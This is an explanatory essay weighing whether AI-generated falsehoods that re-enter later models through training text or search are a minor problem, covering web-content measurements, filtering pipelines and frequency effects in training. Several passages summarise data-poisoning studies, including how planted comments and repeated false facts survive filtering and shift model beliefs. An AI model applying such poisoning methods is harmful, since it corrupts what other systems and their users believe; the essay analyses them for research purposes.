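# The case that recirculated AI falsehoods are a minor problem

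## How an AI error can return to a later model, and what sceptics claim

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Some of their output is false, and people publish a good deal of AI-written text on the web. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), the web is the largest source of training text for new models. Many chatbots also search it before they answer. A false statement that an AI system first produced can therefore end up in a later system's training text or search results, which makes it a *recirculated falsehood*.

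Some writers expect recirculated AI falsehoods to become accepted as fact, while sceptics think they do little harm. Which side is right depends on what happens to a false statement between the first model and the last reader.

### The path of one false statement

Suppose a user asks a chatbot when a small-town bridge opened, and it answers 1894 when the correct year is 1911. The user runs a local history site and puts the date into an article without checking it. Presumably most errors never get this far, since most people who receive a wrong answer do not publish it.

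Next, a crawler, a program that follows links and stores copies of the pages it reaches, has to find the article. Developers often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies. Its pages make up 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

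The developers then clean the collected pages. Software removes menus and advertising, discards pages that are too short, too repetitive or in the wrong language, and scores the rest for quality. The Dolma 3 filters measure features such as word length and the ratio of symbols to words. None of them checks dates against a record, so a fluent article with the wrong year should pass about as easily as the same article with the right one. Some developers also have a model rephrase web pages before training, but this does not reliably remove falsehoods either. Graf and colleagues found that about two thirds of the claims they had written to shift a model's beliefs remained after rephrasing.

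If the article survives, it enters *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each next piece of text in a huge corpus, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next piece slightly more probable. The article therefore makes "1894" slightly more probable after words about the bridge's opening, while every page that gives 1911 makes it less probable. If there are a hundred such pages, the article probably has no effect on the model's answers, but if it is the only page on the subject, no other page counteracts the error.

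Training on many repetitions of a false claim can make a model prefer it to the truth. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals, with a thousand statements for each altered fact. On direct tests, the models then preferred the wrong capital 95.8–100% of the time, with no special cue in the question. One article with an error about a bridge would give a model far less exposure to the falsehood.

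*Post-training* turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, people's preferences between answers, and rewards for good results. This stage can teach a model to reject well-known myths and to decline to answer when it lacks the information, which is called *abstention*. It is unlikely to affect a model's answer about the date of one bridge, since probably nobody has written a training example about it.

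Even if the date never gets into the model through training, it can come back through *retrieval*, in which a chatbot fetches documents, usually by web search, for the model to read before it answers. The article only has to rank well for a question about the bridge. Something similar happened in 2023, after the information scientist Daniel Griffin posted on a blog two false chatbot answers about Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Griffin meant them as examples of error and added a disclaimer that they were untrue, but the posts still influenced search rankings and, through them, another chatbot's output, as TechSpot's *AI hallucinations can influence search results and other AI* describes.

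At the end of the path another user asks about the bridge, reads 1894, and perhaps publishes it again.

### Inherited errors and fresh errors

An *inherited error* is a wrong answer that a model gives because its training text or its sources contained the falsehood. A *fresh error* is one that the model makes up, with no source in the training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, makes a similar distinction. It calls a false answer "imitative" if the answer has a high likelihood on the training text. The early model GPT-3 answered that people who crack their knuckles a lot may develop arthritis, which many people believe and write. GPT-3 also multiplied 1,241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643, because it had failed to learn arithmetic and not because the wrong number had to be on some web page.

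In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that ordinary pretraining leads to new errors even when every document in the corpus is true. The clearest case is arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which a model cannot work out from a pattern. Their result applies to a *calibrated* model, roughly one whose probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. On arbitrary facts, such a model's error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training, minus correction terms that are small for large corpora and questions with many possible wrong answers. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model straight out of pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues treat errors copied from false documents ("garbage in, garbage out") as a separate cause, which can raise the rate further.

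The two kinds of error look the same in a model's output. When a later model answers 1894, finding out where the date came from requires retraining the model without the article and checking whether the answer changes.

The bridge date began as a mistake, but pretraining would have treated a deliberate deception the same way, because it works on the words and has no access to the reasons behind them. Writers disagree about whether deception requires intent, and so about whether a model can deceive, but the loop works the same way in either case. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual paper on AI misinformation, describes AI falsehoods as arising without intent or awareness. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) counts the repetition of common myths as deceptive in a weaker sense, because the system systematically causes false beliefs while pursuing a goal other than truth, namely predicting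 text. Intent does matter when a falsehood is published. Someone who wants it to spread can post it many times and choose pages that crawlers are likely to visit, whereas the owner of the history site posts it once.

### A different question from model collapse

Much of the public alarm about AI text on the web concerns *model collapse*, the degradation researchers see when they repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models* brought the idea to general readers in 2023 by describing an experiment in which the tenth model in such a series answered a prompt about historical English architecture with gibberish about jackrabbits. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight different definitions of collapse. Several concern a model's average error over all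 real text, while others concern a loss of variety, such as the disappearance of rare material.

Collapse in most of these senses concerns a model's overall quality, while recirculation concerns particular false beliefs, and either can occur without the other. A model could acquire the wrong date for the bridge with almost no change in its average error, or grow bland and repetitive without adopting any new falsehood. The closest of the eight definitions is the appearance of "hallucinated data", in which later models produce material that the original real data do not support. Even that definition does not require that anybody believe the material or that it concern a matter of fact.

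### The sceptical case and the worry

The sceptics make three arguments. The *dilution argument* is that one false statement has little effect because far more correct text covers the same fact. The *correction argument* is that post-training and web search catch many of the falsehoods that models still learn. The *accuracy argument* is that models' scores on factual tests have risen while AI text spread across the web, which would be surprising if recirculated falsehoods did much damage.

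Most of the dilution argument comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, although they were writing about model collapse. They point out that AI text accumulates alongside older human text rather than replacing it, that developers get better at filtering, and that AI text improves as models do. The accuracy argument shares this last premise. They concede that some rare material will be lost, and that models trained on hallucinated facts may be especially harmful to search companies. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) measured the web itself in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. AI-made and AI-assisted sites became common among new websites between 2022 and 2025, but the rate of false statements in their monthly samples showed no significant link with the amount of AI text. Most of the US adults they surveyed believed there was one. However, monthly averages are poorly suited to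 detecting errors about bridges, and the study leaves open whether accuracy will fall as successive models train on each other's output.

Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces some inherited errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. By contrast, several models gave the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) misinformation about claims circulating online, both before and after it had published its own articles on them.

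Jason Hu, who works on research integrity at the publisher Taylor & Francis, gives the fullest statement of the opposing view in *When Errors Become Consensus*, a 2026 essay for the blog The Scholarly Kitchen. Hu warns of *synthetic consensus*, in which a claim comes to look credible mainly because papers, databases and AI systems repeat it without independently testing it. Hu defines this by three conditions: people reuse the claim widely without going back to the evidence; the claim appears in several layers of the knowledge system at once, such as reviews, textbooks and AI models; and each reuse makes it look more legitimate.

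The strongest version of the worry is that science corrects itself only if corrections keep up with errors, and corrections were slow even before AI. Hu cites a trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease that was retracted in 2008 over falsified data. Eleven years later, more than 100 publications had cited it positively, almost none of them mentioning the retraction. On this view, language models make things worse because they make claims very easy to restate, they leave out the original doubts, and retraction notices mostly fail to reach them. This undermines the dilution argument, since the "correct text" that should outweigh an error may consist of copies of the error. Hu includes honest mistakes in this concern, writing in a reply to a reader that the system amplifies error and dishonesty in the same way.

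The omega-3 case is good evidence that news of retractions fails to spread, but it involves people citing other people. To argue that AI also passes errors on, Hu relies on results about model collapse and on an argument that AI narrows the range of research. Neither traces a particular false claim from one model to the next. This may well happen, but the essay does not establish how often.

### What "minor" would mean

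The dispute is hard to settle while "minor" stays vague. It can mean two things that researchers could test.

On one reading, recirculated falsehoods are minor if they add little to the errors that models make anyway. This could be tested with two models that differ only in that every recirculated falsehood has been removed from one model's training data and search results. The sceptic predicts that the other model's rate of wrong answers would be only slightly higher. The result of Kalai and colleagues suggests that even the model with the cleaned data would have a high error rate on rare facts. Inheriting the date 1894 adds no error if the later model would have invented a date for the bridge anyway, but it adds one if the model would have answered "I don't know".

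On the other reading, recirculated falsehoods are minor if they are not concentrated in questions where users cannot check the answer. Users would soon catch a wrong date for the French Revolution, but they might miss a wrong dose for an obscure drug. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies which found that models fabricate most about things that are rare in their training text. It adds that rare and specialised terms are common in medicine and law, where people turn to a model because they lack expertise. Those findings concern made-up answers in general, but if inherited errors follow the same pattern, even a small number could do harm where users are least able to catch them. The sceptic therefore has to show both that the total is small and that the errors are not concentrated in such areas.

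### Why a small average does not protect every fact

Both readings depend on how the stages combine. For the route through training, the chance that a false statement ends as a wrong answer is a product:

P(wrong answer) = P(published) × P(crawled) × P(kept by filters) × P(absorbed in pretraining) × P(survives post-training)

Each factor is the chance that a statement passes that stage, given that it has passed the earlier ones. Sceptics are right on their central point that one small factor makes the whole product small.

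Graf and colleagues measured part of such a chain for text that an outsider plants in the comment sections of web pages. They detected comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted in simulation, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 0.13% of crawled pages. In their two larger models, less than 15% of the effect remained after post-training on sample conversations. Those models had at most 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is tiny by current standards. The planted text also promoted one brand over another, so the figures are only a rough guide to what happens to false dates.

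Even so, 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. The 3.4% also doesn't apply to a comment that is already on a page, so such a comment has about a 4% chance of reaching the training text. If fifty sites carry the same false comment and each copy independently has that 4% chance, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%. Real copies are not independent, and filters that remove duplicates would lower the figure, but repetition clearly makes the comment more likely to reach the training text.

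An average also hides differences between facts. In a hypothetical set of a thousand recirculated falsehoods, 990 concern well-documented matters, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a wrong answer. The other ten concern obscure matters like the bridge, and each has a one-in-two chance. The average is about 0.6%, which a sceptic could fairly call minor, but about five of the ten obscure falsehoods would still produce wrong answers.

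An error can also return through retrieval, where the factors to multiply are different. A page that the training filters excluded can still rank first in a search if the search engine has indexed it and no other page answers the question better.

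## How much AI text reaches the web and the training data

Researchers have mostly counted AI text on the web rather than AI falsehoods, and their headline figures range from a tenth to a half. Much of that variation comes from differences in what they counted, and some from errors by AI-text detectors.

### Five counts of AI text

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* is the largest count. It draws on 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of main text, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. About 24% of the pages from August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. That share has grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

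The growth is concentrated on lower-ranked sites. The researchers sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the lowest, which is made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the overall increase. This supports the sceptic's case for well-known sites, but the local history site with the wrong bridge date would be in a low tier, and such sites are sometimes the only source on their subject.

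*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. It found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at English articles and listicles of at least 100 words. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, Graphite found that about half of those published since early 2025 were mostly AI text.

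In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) classified whole websites using 15 pages from each. They found that 20.9% of the English sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consisted mostly of machine-written prose, up from 2.0% in late 2022. They call this a lower bound because their free detector misses text from the newest models. Dolezal and colleagues estimated that about 35% of new English websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025.

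| Study | What it counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | Pages in all languages, 500 characters or more | August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages, 500 characters or more | August 2026 | 32.8% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
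| He and Govindan | English sites made up mostly of AI text | January–July 2026 | 20.9% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles and listicles | Early 2025 to March 2026 | About 50% |

### Why the figures differ

The two Pew figures come from the same snapshot and the same detector, so the difference between them shows how much the denominator matters. The overall share is lower because the web holds decades of pages written before chatbots existed. The 35% figure is less reliable than the 10% figure, however, because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date and these pages are not a random subset of the web, according to the Pew Research Center's methodology.

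The argument that human writing dilutes AI falsehoods is weaker for recent facts than the overall share of AI text suggests. A training corpus that combines many years of snapshots contains mostly older text, so people wrote the large majority of its text about the dates of the French Revolution. Only new pages cover an event from 2026, and perhaps a third to a half of those were written at least partly with AI.

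Detector error explains another part of the spread. A detector misses some AI text and raises false alarms on some human text. If *p* is the true share of AI pages, then

flagged share = *p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-alarm rate

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* corrects for both false alarms and misses in AI detection. The researchers estimated false alarms from pages archived before 2022, when the web contained almost no chatbot text, and misses from test sets of known AI text. Their main detector, Open Pangram, caught 72% of the fully AI-generated texts in one large English test set. The Pew team used the same detector but did not correct for misses.

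This correction explains only part of the gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% for English-only pages in the same archive a month later. With a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, Pew's figure rises only to about 13%. Part of the remaining gap again comes from which pages were counted. Pew mentions no minimum length in its methodology, whereas the other study's 500-character rule excluded about 42% of archived pages. If none of the short pages contained AI text, 13% of all pages would be about 22% of the longer ones.

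The rest probably comes from how strictly each team applied the detector. On English pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's set-up flagged about 1%, while the other team's flagged 4.5%. A stricter set-up wrongly flags fewer human-written pages but misses more AI text. So for English pages a tenth looks like the minimum, and a third is a reasonable estimate if the test sets resemble real web pages.

Graphite's flat line is compatible with the accelerating growth in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, because Graphite's line covers only new articles, while the paper covers everything online. If new pages replaced a third of the archive each year and AI consistently wrote half of them, an overall AI share of 10% would climb to 23% after one year and 32% after two, and eventually level off at 50%.

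These counts don't measure falsehood, because most of them include human articles that a chatbot merely edited, and a machine-written page can be entirely correct. They also don't set an upper limit on recirculated falsehoods. The owner of the history site wrote the bridge article and took only the date from a chatbot, so a detector should classify the page as human even though it contains the error.

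### Is the web becoming less accurate?

Dolezal and colleagues tested this directly with 33 monthly samples of newly archived websites from August 2022 to May 2025. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each site, such as dates and statistics. Fifty paid annotators then looked for evidence in established sources and marked each claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims marked refuted.

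If AI text were making the web less accurate, months with more AI text should have had higher error rates. Error rates in those months were, if anything, slightly lower (correlation −0.19), but chance could easily produce a correlation of that size (p = 0.27).

How strongly this result supports the sceptic depends on how weak a correlation the test could detect. With 33 data points, it had at least an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level only if the true correlation was about 0.47 or higher. This threshold comes from converting the correlation *r* to *z* = atanh(*r*), which has a standard error of 1/√30, or about 0.183. The true *z* must then be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.183 = 0.51, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47.

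The 95% confidence interval, about −0.50 to 0.16, rules out a strong positive correlation only for the error rates as measured, and those were very noisy. Each annotator checked claims from five articles, so the study covered at most 250 articles and 1,250 claims, or about 38 claims a month. If 5% of claims on the web are false, a typical month's sample would contain about two false ones, and chance alone would typically move the measured monthly rate by about 3.5 percentage points in either direction.

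That noise could easily hide a real effect. Suppose that 5% of claims on human-written sites are false, compared with 8% on AI-written sites. As the AI share of new sites rose from zero to 35%, the overall error rate would rise by only one percentage point, and the expected correlation would be below 0.1. The expected correlation would reach 0.47 only if more than 20% of the claims on AI-written sites were false. The study is therefore decent evidence against a collapse in accuracy, but only weak evidence that AI text leaves accuracy unchanged.

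The scoring also leaves out many of the errors that matter most here. An annotator who spent a couple of minutes checking the opening date of a small-town bridge would probably find nothing and choose "not enough evidence", which did not count as an error. Comparing AI-written and human-written sites from the same months would also have been a more sensitive test. Dolezal and colleagues compared them this way for similarity of meaning and found AI-written sites 33% more alike than human-written ones, but for accuracy they report only the monthly correlation.

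### What filtering removes

The share of AI text in training data differs from the share on the web because developers discard most web pages before training. *AICC* (2025), which presents a large web corpus, describes a typical filtering sequence. Software first deletes exact copies of pages, then uses a small classifier to identify and remove pages in unwanted languages. Rules about form then filter pages by features such as repetition and the share of words that contain a letter. Blacklists remove pages with certain addresses or keywords, and a last step deletes near-duplicates. As with the Dolma 3 filters, none of these steps checks whether a claim is true.

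The removal of near-duplicates matters most for the dilution argument, because it changes how many pages there are on each side. A well-documented case is FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes. Its developers at the AI company Hugging Face compared pages by their overlapping strings of words. For two pages with similarity *s*, the chance of a match was

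1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

This gives 92% for a similarity of 0.8 and 56% for 0.7, but only about 5% for 0.5. The procedure removes copied articles but mostly keeps reworded ones. A chatbot words its answer slightly differently each time, so ten AI-written articles that repeat the date 1894 could all remain, while a correct news story that fifty newspapers reprinted word for word could be reduced to a single copy.

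Another of the company's choices supports the sceptic's case. Removing duplicates across all the snapshots barely improved the resulting models, so the team deduplicated each snapshot separately. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear in FineWeb many times, and pages that old tend to predate chatbots.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, tested how well such filters recognise worthless text. They studied tools that some website owners use against AI crawlers, including Nepenthes. Nepenthes serves crawlers endless machine-made pages whose phrases look like English but make no sense together. When the researchers ran archived Nepenthes pages through FineWeb's pipeline, it kept 3.0% of them.

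The pipeline kept 3.0% of the nonsense and 8.7% of a raw sample of Common Crawl pages. But only 28% of the raw sample was English, and FineWeb is an English corpus, so ordinary English pages must have survived at a rate of roughly 31%, about ten times the rate for the nonsense. Filtering clearly removes a good deal of junk, although one Nepenthes page reached the released version of FineWeb.

Fluent falsehoods are harder to filter out, because neither FineWeb's filters nor those of C4, an older corpus, favour text for being correct. Zhang and colleagues also collected output from a service that generates readable text with deliberate errors, and human annotators found defects in about 70% of the text documents they checked. FineWeb's pipeline kept 13.0% of this text, a smaller share than it kept of ordinary English pages, but mostly because of the text's format. Much of it resembled technical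 documentation, and the rule about words with letters in them removed most of it. The pipeline kept only 0.3% of genuine technical documentation. C4's rules kept 51% of the false text and 55% of the genuine documentation.

### How AI shapes the idea of quality

Many developers add a classifier that scores the remaining pages for quality and keeps only the best. These classifiers are trained on examples, many of them AI-generated. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier used to build DCLM, a widely used open corpus. Its examples of good text were AI-generated instructions with their answers and popular explanations from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, while its bad examples were random web pages. The classifier therefore favours pages that resemble the good examples.

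For a similar classifier, *GneissWeb* (2025) used 200,000 examples of good text, 190,000 of them written by an AI model. To build FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, Hugging Face instead had a Llama model grade about half a million web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the grades, and removed the 92% of FineWeb that scored too low.

These classifiers tend to rate AI text highly. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that the FineWeb-Edu classifier gave an entirely AI-generated corpus the highest average score of six English corpora, while ordinary FineWeb text averaged 1.21 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues report a more worrying result for the sceptic, that DCLM's classifier put 42.6% of the deliberately false text above its cut-off, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The classifier scores clear explanatory prose highly, and the false text was written that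 way.

Data curation does not always favor AI text. *One Model Is Not a Crowd* (2026) ran social media comments through standard curation steps. Human comments survived about as often as comments by several AI models instructed to cover different topics, and both survived more often than comments by a single model. Filters for repetition and near-duplicates remove more AI text when it is monotonous.

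A strict quality filter can also make a favoured kind of page much more common in the training data than on the web. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, a kind of page that always passes the filter makes up 20 times as large a share of the filtered data. *Gaperon* (2025) calculated this for test questions that had leaked onto the web, which DCLM's classifier ranked very highly. Chatbot answers on question-and-answer pages have a similar form, and their share could grow in the same way. The share of pages with AI text could therefore be higher than 24% in a filtered corpus.

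After filtering, developers decide how many times to include each source in the training data. If they include an encyclopedia three times, a correct date in it counts roughly three times as much as the same date on an ordinary page. This step comes closest to a judgement about truth, because encyclopedias and journals have editors who correct errors. It helps only with subjects those sources cover.

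A filter trained on trusted sources can also select for their style. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Such a filter may drop an amateur historian's accurate page and keep a polished page with the wrong date.

The supply of well-maintained sources open to AI crawlers is shrinking too. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier count in which more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 fully restricted AI crawlers between 2023 and 2024. Sites that publish AI text to attract visitors presumably have less reason to restrict them.

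Filters may well keep improving, as the sceptics expect. But developers choose filters that raise a model's test scores, and this incentive could weaken. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computing power, unfiltered Common Crawl text would produce better models than filtered text. For some filters, this would take as many as 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, so it is a long-term prospect.

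### An early test on real training data

In 2024, Hugging Face published early evidence on whether AI text in a corpus harms the models trained on it. The team trained two small models on each of the 96 snapshots in FineWeb, and those trained on the last few did well on standard tests. To see whether AI text might be the reason, the team counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

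They concluded that AI text did not seem to harm the models drastically and might even have helped, but they could not say whether this would hold for much larger training runs. The result supports the sceptic on general quality, at the levels of AI text then on the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that the share of .com pages containing AI text rose from about 7% in early 2024 to 29.5% in August 2026. The tests also measured things like common sense and school knowledge, so good results on them are little evidence of how accurate the models are on obscure facts.

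## Why correct text usually outweighs a single error

The effect of a false statement in the training text depends largely on how much other text answers the same question. Models tend to reproduce the frequencies in their training text, so they give little probability to a rare version of a fact. They may also not learn very rare statements at all.

### How training reproduces frequencies

The penalty for each prediction in pretraining is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) sets out the well-known property that this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true probabilities in the text. The loss does not depend on whether the text is correct.

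Suppose that 10,000 pages give the correct date of a battle and 20 pages give the same wrong date, all after the same words. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the wrong date. Each wrong page raises the score of that date by an amount proportional to 1 − *p*, and each correct page lowers it by an amount proportional to *p*. The two effects balance when

20 × (1 − *p*) = 10,000 × *p*

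The solution is *p* = 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. A model that always gives its most likely answer would therefore never give the wrong date. Many chatbots instead pick answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, which would produce the wrong date about once in 500 answers. Developers can make this error rarer by lowering a setting called temperature, which widens the gap between likely and unlikely answers. At a temperature of 0.5, odds of 1 to 500 become 1 to 250,000.

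The wrong date would become the most likely answer only if it appeared on more than 10,000 pages, so one more article with the error makes almost no difference.

Models may repeat the majority version even more often than its share of the text would suggest. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) showed mathematically that recommendation systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, can turn small differences in frequency into disproportionate differences in exposure. If language models do the same with facts, this helps accuracy wherever the majority version is correct.

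### Tests with contradictory training text

Researchers can test the frequency account. If a correct and a false answer appear equally often in a model's training data, the model should give each about half the probability.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. When comparing solutions of equal length, models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 46.7–49.3% of the probability. Larger models, with up to 3.08 billion parameters, stayed within a percentage point of 50%.

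The models did slightly better when the errors were random, giving the correct solution 59% of the probability in the 86-million-parameter model and about 55–57% in the larger ones. One false rule of a different design also got a little less than half the probability, for reasons that remain unclear. But pretraining mostly gave the truth little advantage beyond its frequency, and when a consistent false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model gave it the higher probability in 90% of comparisons. Dilution therefore works only if the correct text is more common.

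These were small models trained on artificial problems. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, used existing Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and well-established facts, such as the capital of France. They gave the models *continued pretraining*, which is more training of the original kind on new documents, and varied the share of those documents that stated a false version of a fact.

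| False share of the new documents | False answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55% |

False answers became more common as the false share rose, as the frequency account predicts, but the match was not exact. A model that matched the frequencies and always gave its most likely answer should have given no false answers at a 10% share. Some of the 5–9% may be mistakes the models already made before the extra training.

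The experiment also shows a case that the dilution argument does not cover. The new documents covered only the chosen facts, so the many correct pages from the original pretraining no longer counteracted the errors. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. When a developer updates a model this way, the ratio of correct to false text in the new documents may matter more than the ratio on the whole web.

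### What a simple page count leaves out

The 0.2% figure assumes that every page has equal weight, that users word the question as the pages do, and that the pages are independent of each other. None of these is quite true.

A page's style affects how much it influences what a model learns. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and two conflicting sets of facts about each. They wrote up each set five times in its own style and trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the social-media version in 60.7% of tests, and to the well-spelled version than to the badly spelled one in 59.5%. For Pythia-6.9B, the newspaper-style version had a higher probability than the social-media version in 77.3% of tests.

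The team attributes this to models learning which features are typical of text that agrees with most other text. When the team added made-up newspaper names to the biographies, the model came to favour the newspapers whose other claims matched the majority. Its preference for newspaper style over novels reversed after training on data in which the newspaper-style texts usually contradicted the rest.

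This helps the correct version when established publications carry it and the false version appears in careless posts. But chatbots also write formal, well-spelled prose, so their errors may get the same advantage. In the battle example, each false page would need 500 times the weight of a correct page to have equal influence overall, and these results don't suggest an effect that large. Style could matter much more where the numbers of correct and false pages are close.

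The wording of the question matters because a model predicts what follows particular words. Suppose 30 of the 10,020 pages use a local nickname for the battle, and 15 of those 30 have the wrong date. A question that uses the nickname could then get the wrong date about half the time, even though 99.8% of the pages are correct.

Other errors in the conversation can have a similar effect. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B complete factual sentences about the languages people speak. The probability of the right answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. A user who already believes several related falsehoods may therefore be more likely to receive another.

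Ravfogel and colleagues propose that models learn this because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are only a rough stand-in for factual errors. If the explanation is right, a page full of obvious falsehoods may have little influence on how a model answers an ordinary question, because the model associates the page's claims with that kind of page. An AI-written article that is accurate except for one date lacks the other falsehoods that would mark it as unreliable.

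The pages are not independent either, because websites copy each other and developers change the number of copies. Removing near-duplicates, as in FineWeb, leaves most reworded pages in place, and developers may then include trusted sources more than once. The table applies such changes to the battle example one after another, using invented numbers.

| Change | Correct pages | False pages | False share |
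|---|---|---|---|
| Original count | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Removing near-duplicates leaves 1,000 correct pages | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| AI-written sites reword the error on 200 more pages | 1,000 | 220 | 18.0% |
| The developer uses 100 of the correct pages ten times each | 1,900 | 220 | 10.4% |

The correct date remains the most likely answer throughout. But a chatbot that chooses answers in proportion to their probabilities would now give the wrong date about one time in ten, up from one in 500. Reworded copies of the error cause most of this increase, and chatbots produce such copies very easily. Repeating trusted sources reverses part of the increase.

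### Statements too rare to learn

The frequency account describes a model that has learned everything in its training text. Real models have limited capacity, so they may learn nothing usable from a statement that makes up too small a share of the text.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this with biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, and software put these details into sentences with varied wording. The researchers trained open models from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on a mix of these biographies and ordinary web text. To test recall, they gave a model the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthplace is", and counted its completion as correct only if it matched the biography exactly.

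Recall rose abruptly once the biographies made up a large enough share of the training text. These are the results for a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies:

| Share of training text made up of biographies | Details recalled |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would score 0.44%, so at a share of 20% the model had learned essentially nothing about these people. A model with 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, had near-zero recall up to a share of 30% and then reached 80% at a share of 40%.

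The 20% share was spread over 320,000 people. Each biography was about 100 tokens long, so it appeared only once in roughly 160 million tokens.

When biographies made up 20% of the training text, recall stayed near zero in both models even after much longer training. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model until it had seen each about 200 times. As the share fell, the training needed for a given level of recall rose far more than proportionally. So a statement's frequency relative to the rest of the text can matter more than the total number of times a model sees it. Some data-poisoning experiments, examined in a later section, seem to contradict this.

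Deleting data confirmed that frequency matters. With biographies at 20% of the text, the 410-million-parameter model recalled only 0.4% of the details about all 1.28 million people. The researchers then deleted half the people at random but kept biographies at 20% of the text, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. The model now recalled 37.5% of the details about the remaining people. The threshold was sharp, with recall of 39.8% when they kept 56.25% of the people but only 1.2% when they kept 62.5%.

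### Where a model spends its capacity

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model can store only a limited amount of information, about two bits per parameter according to earlier work they cite. Training favours the information that reduces prediction error most per bit stored.

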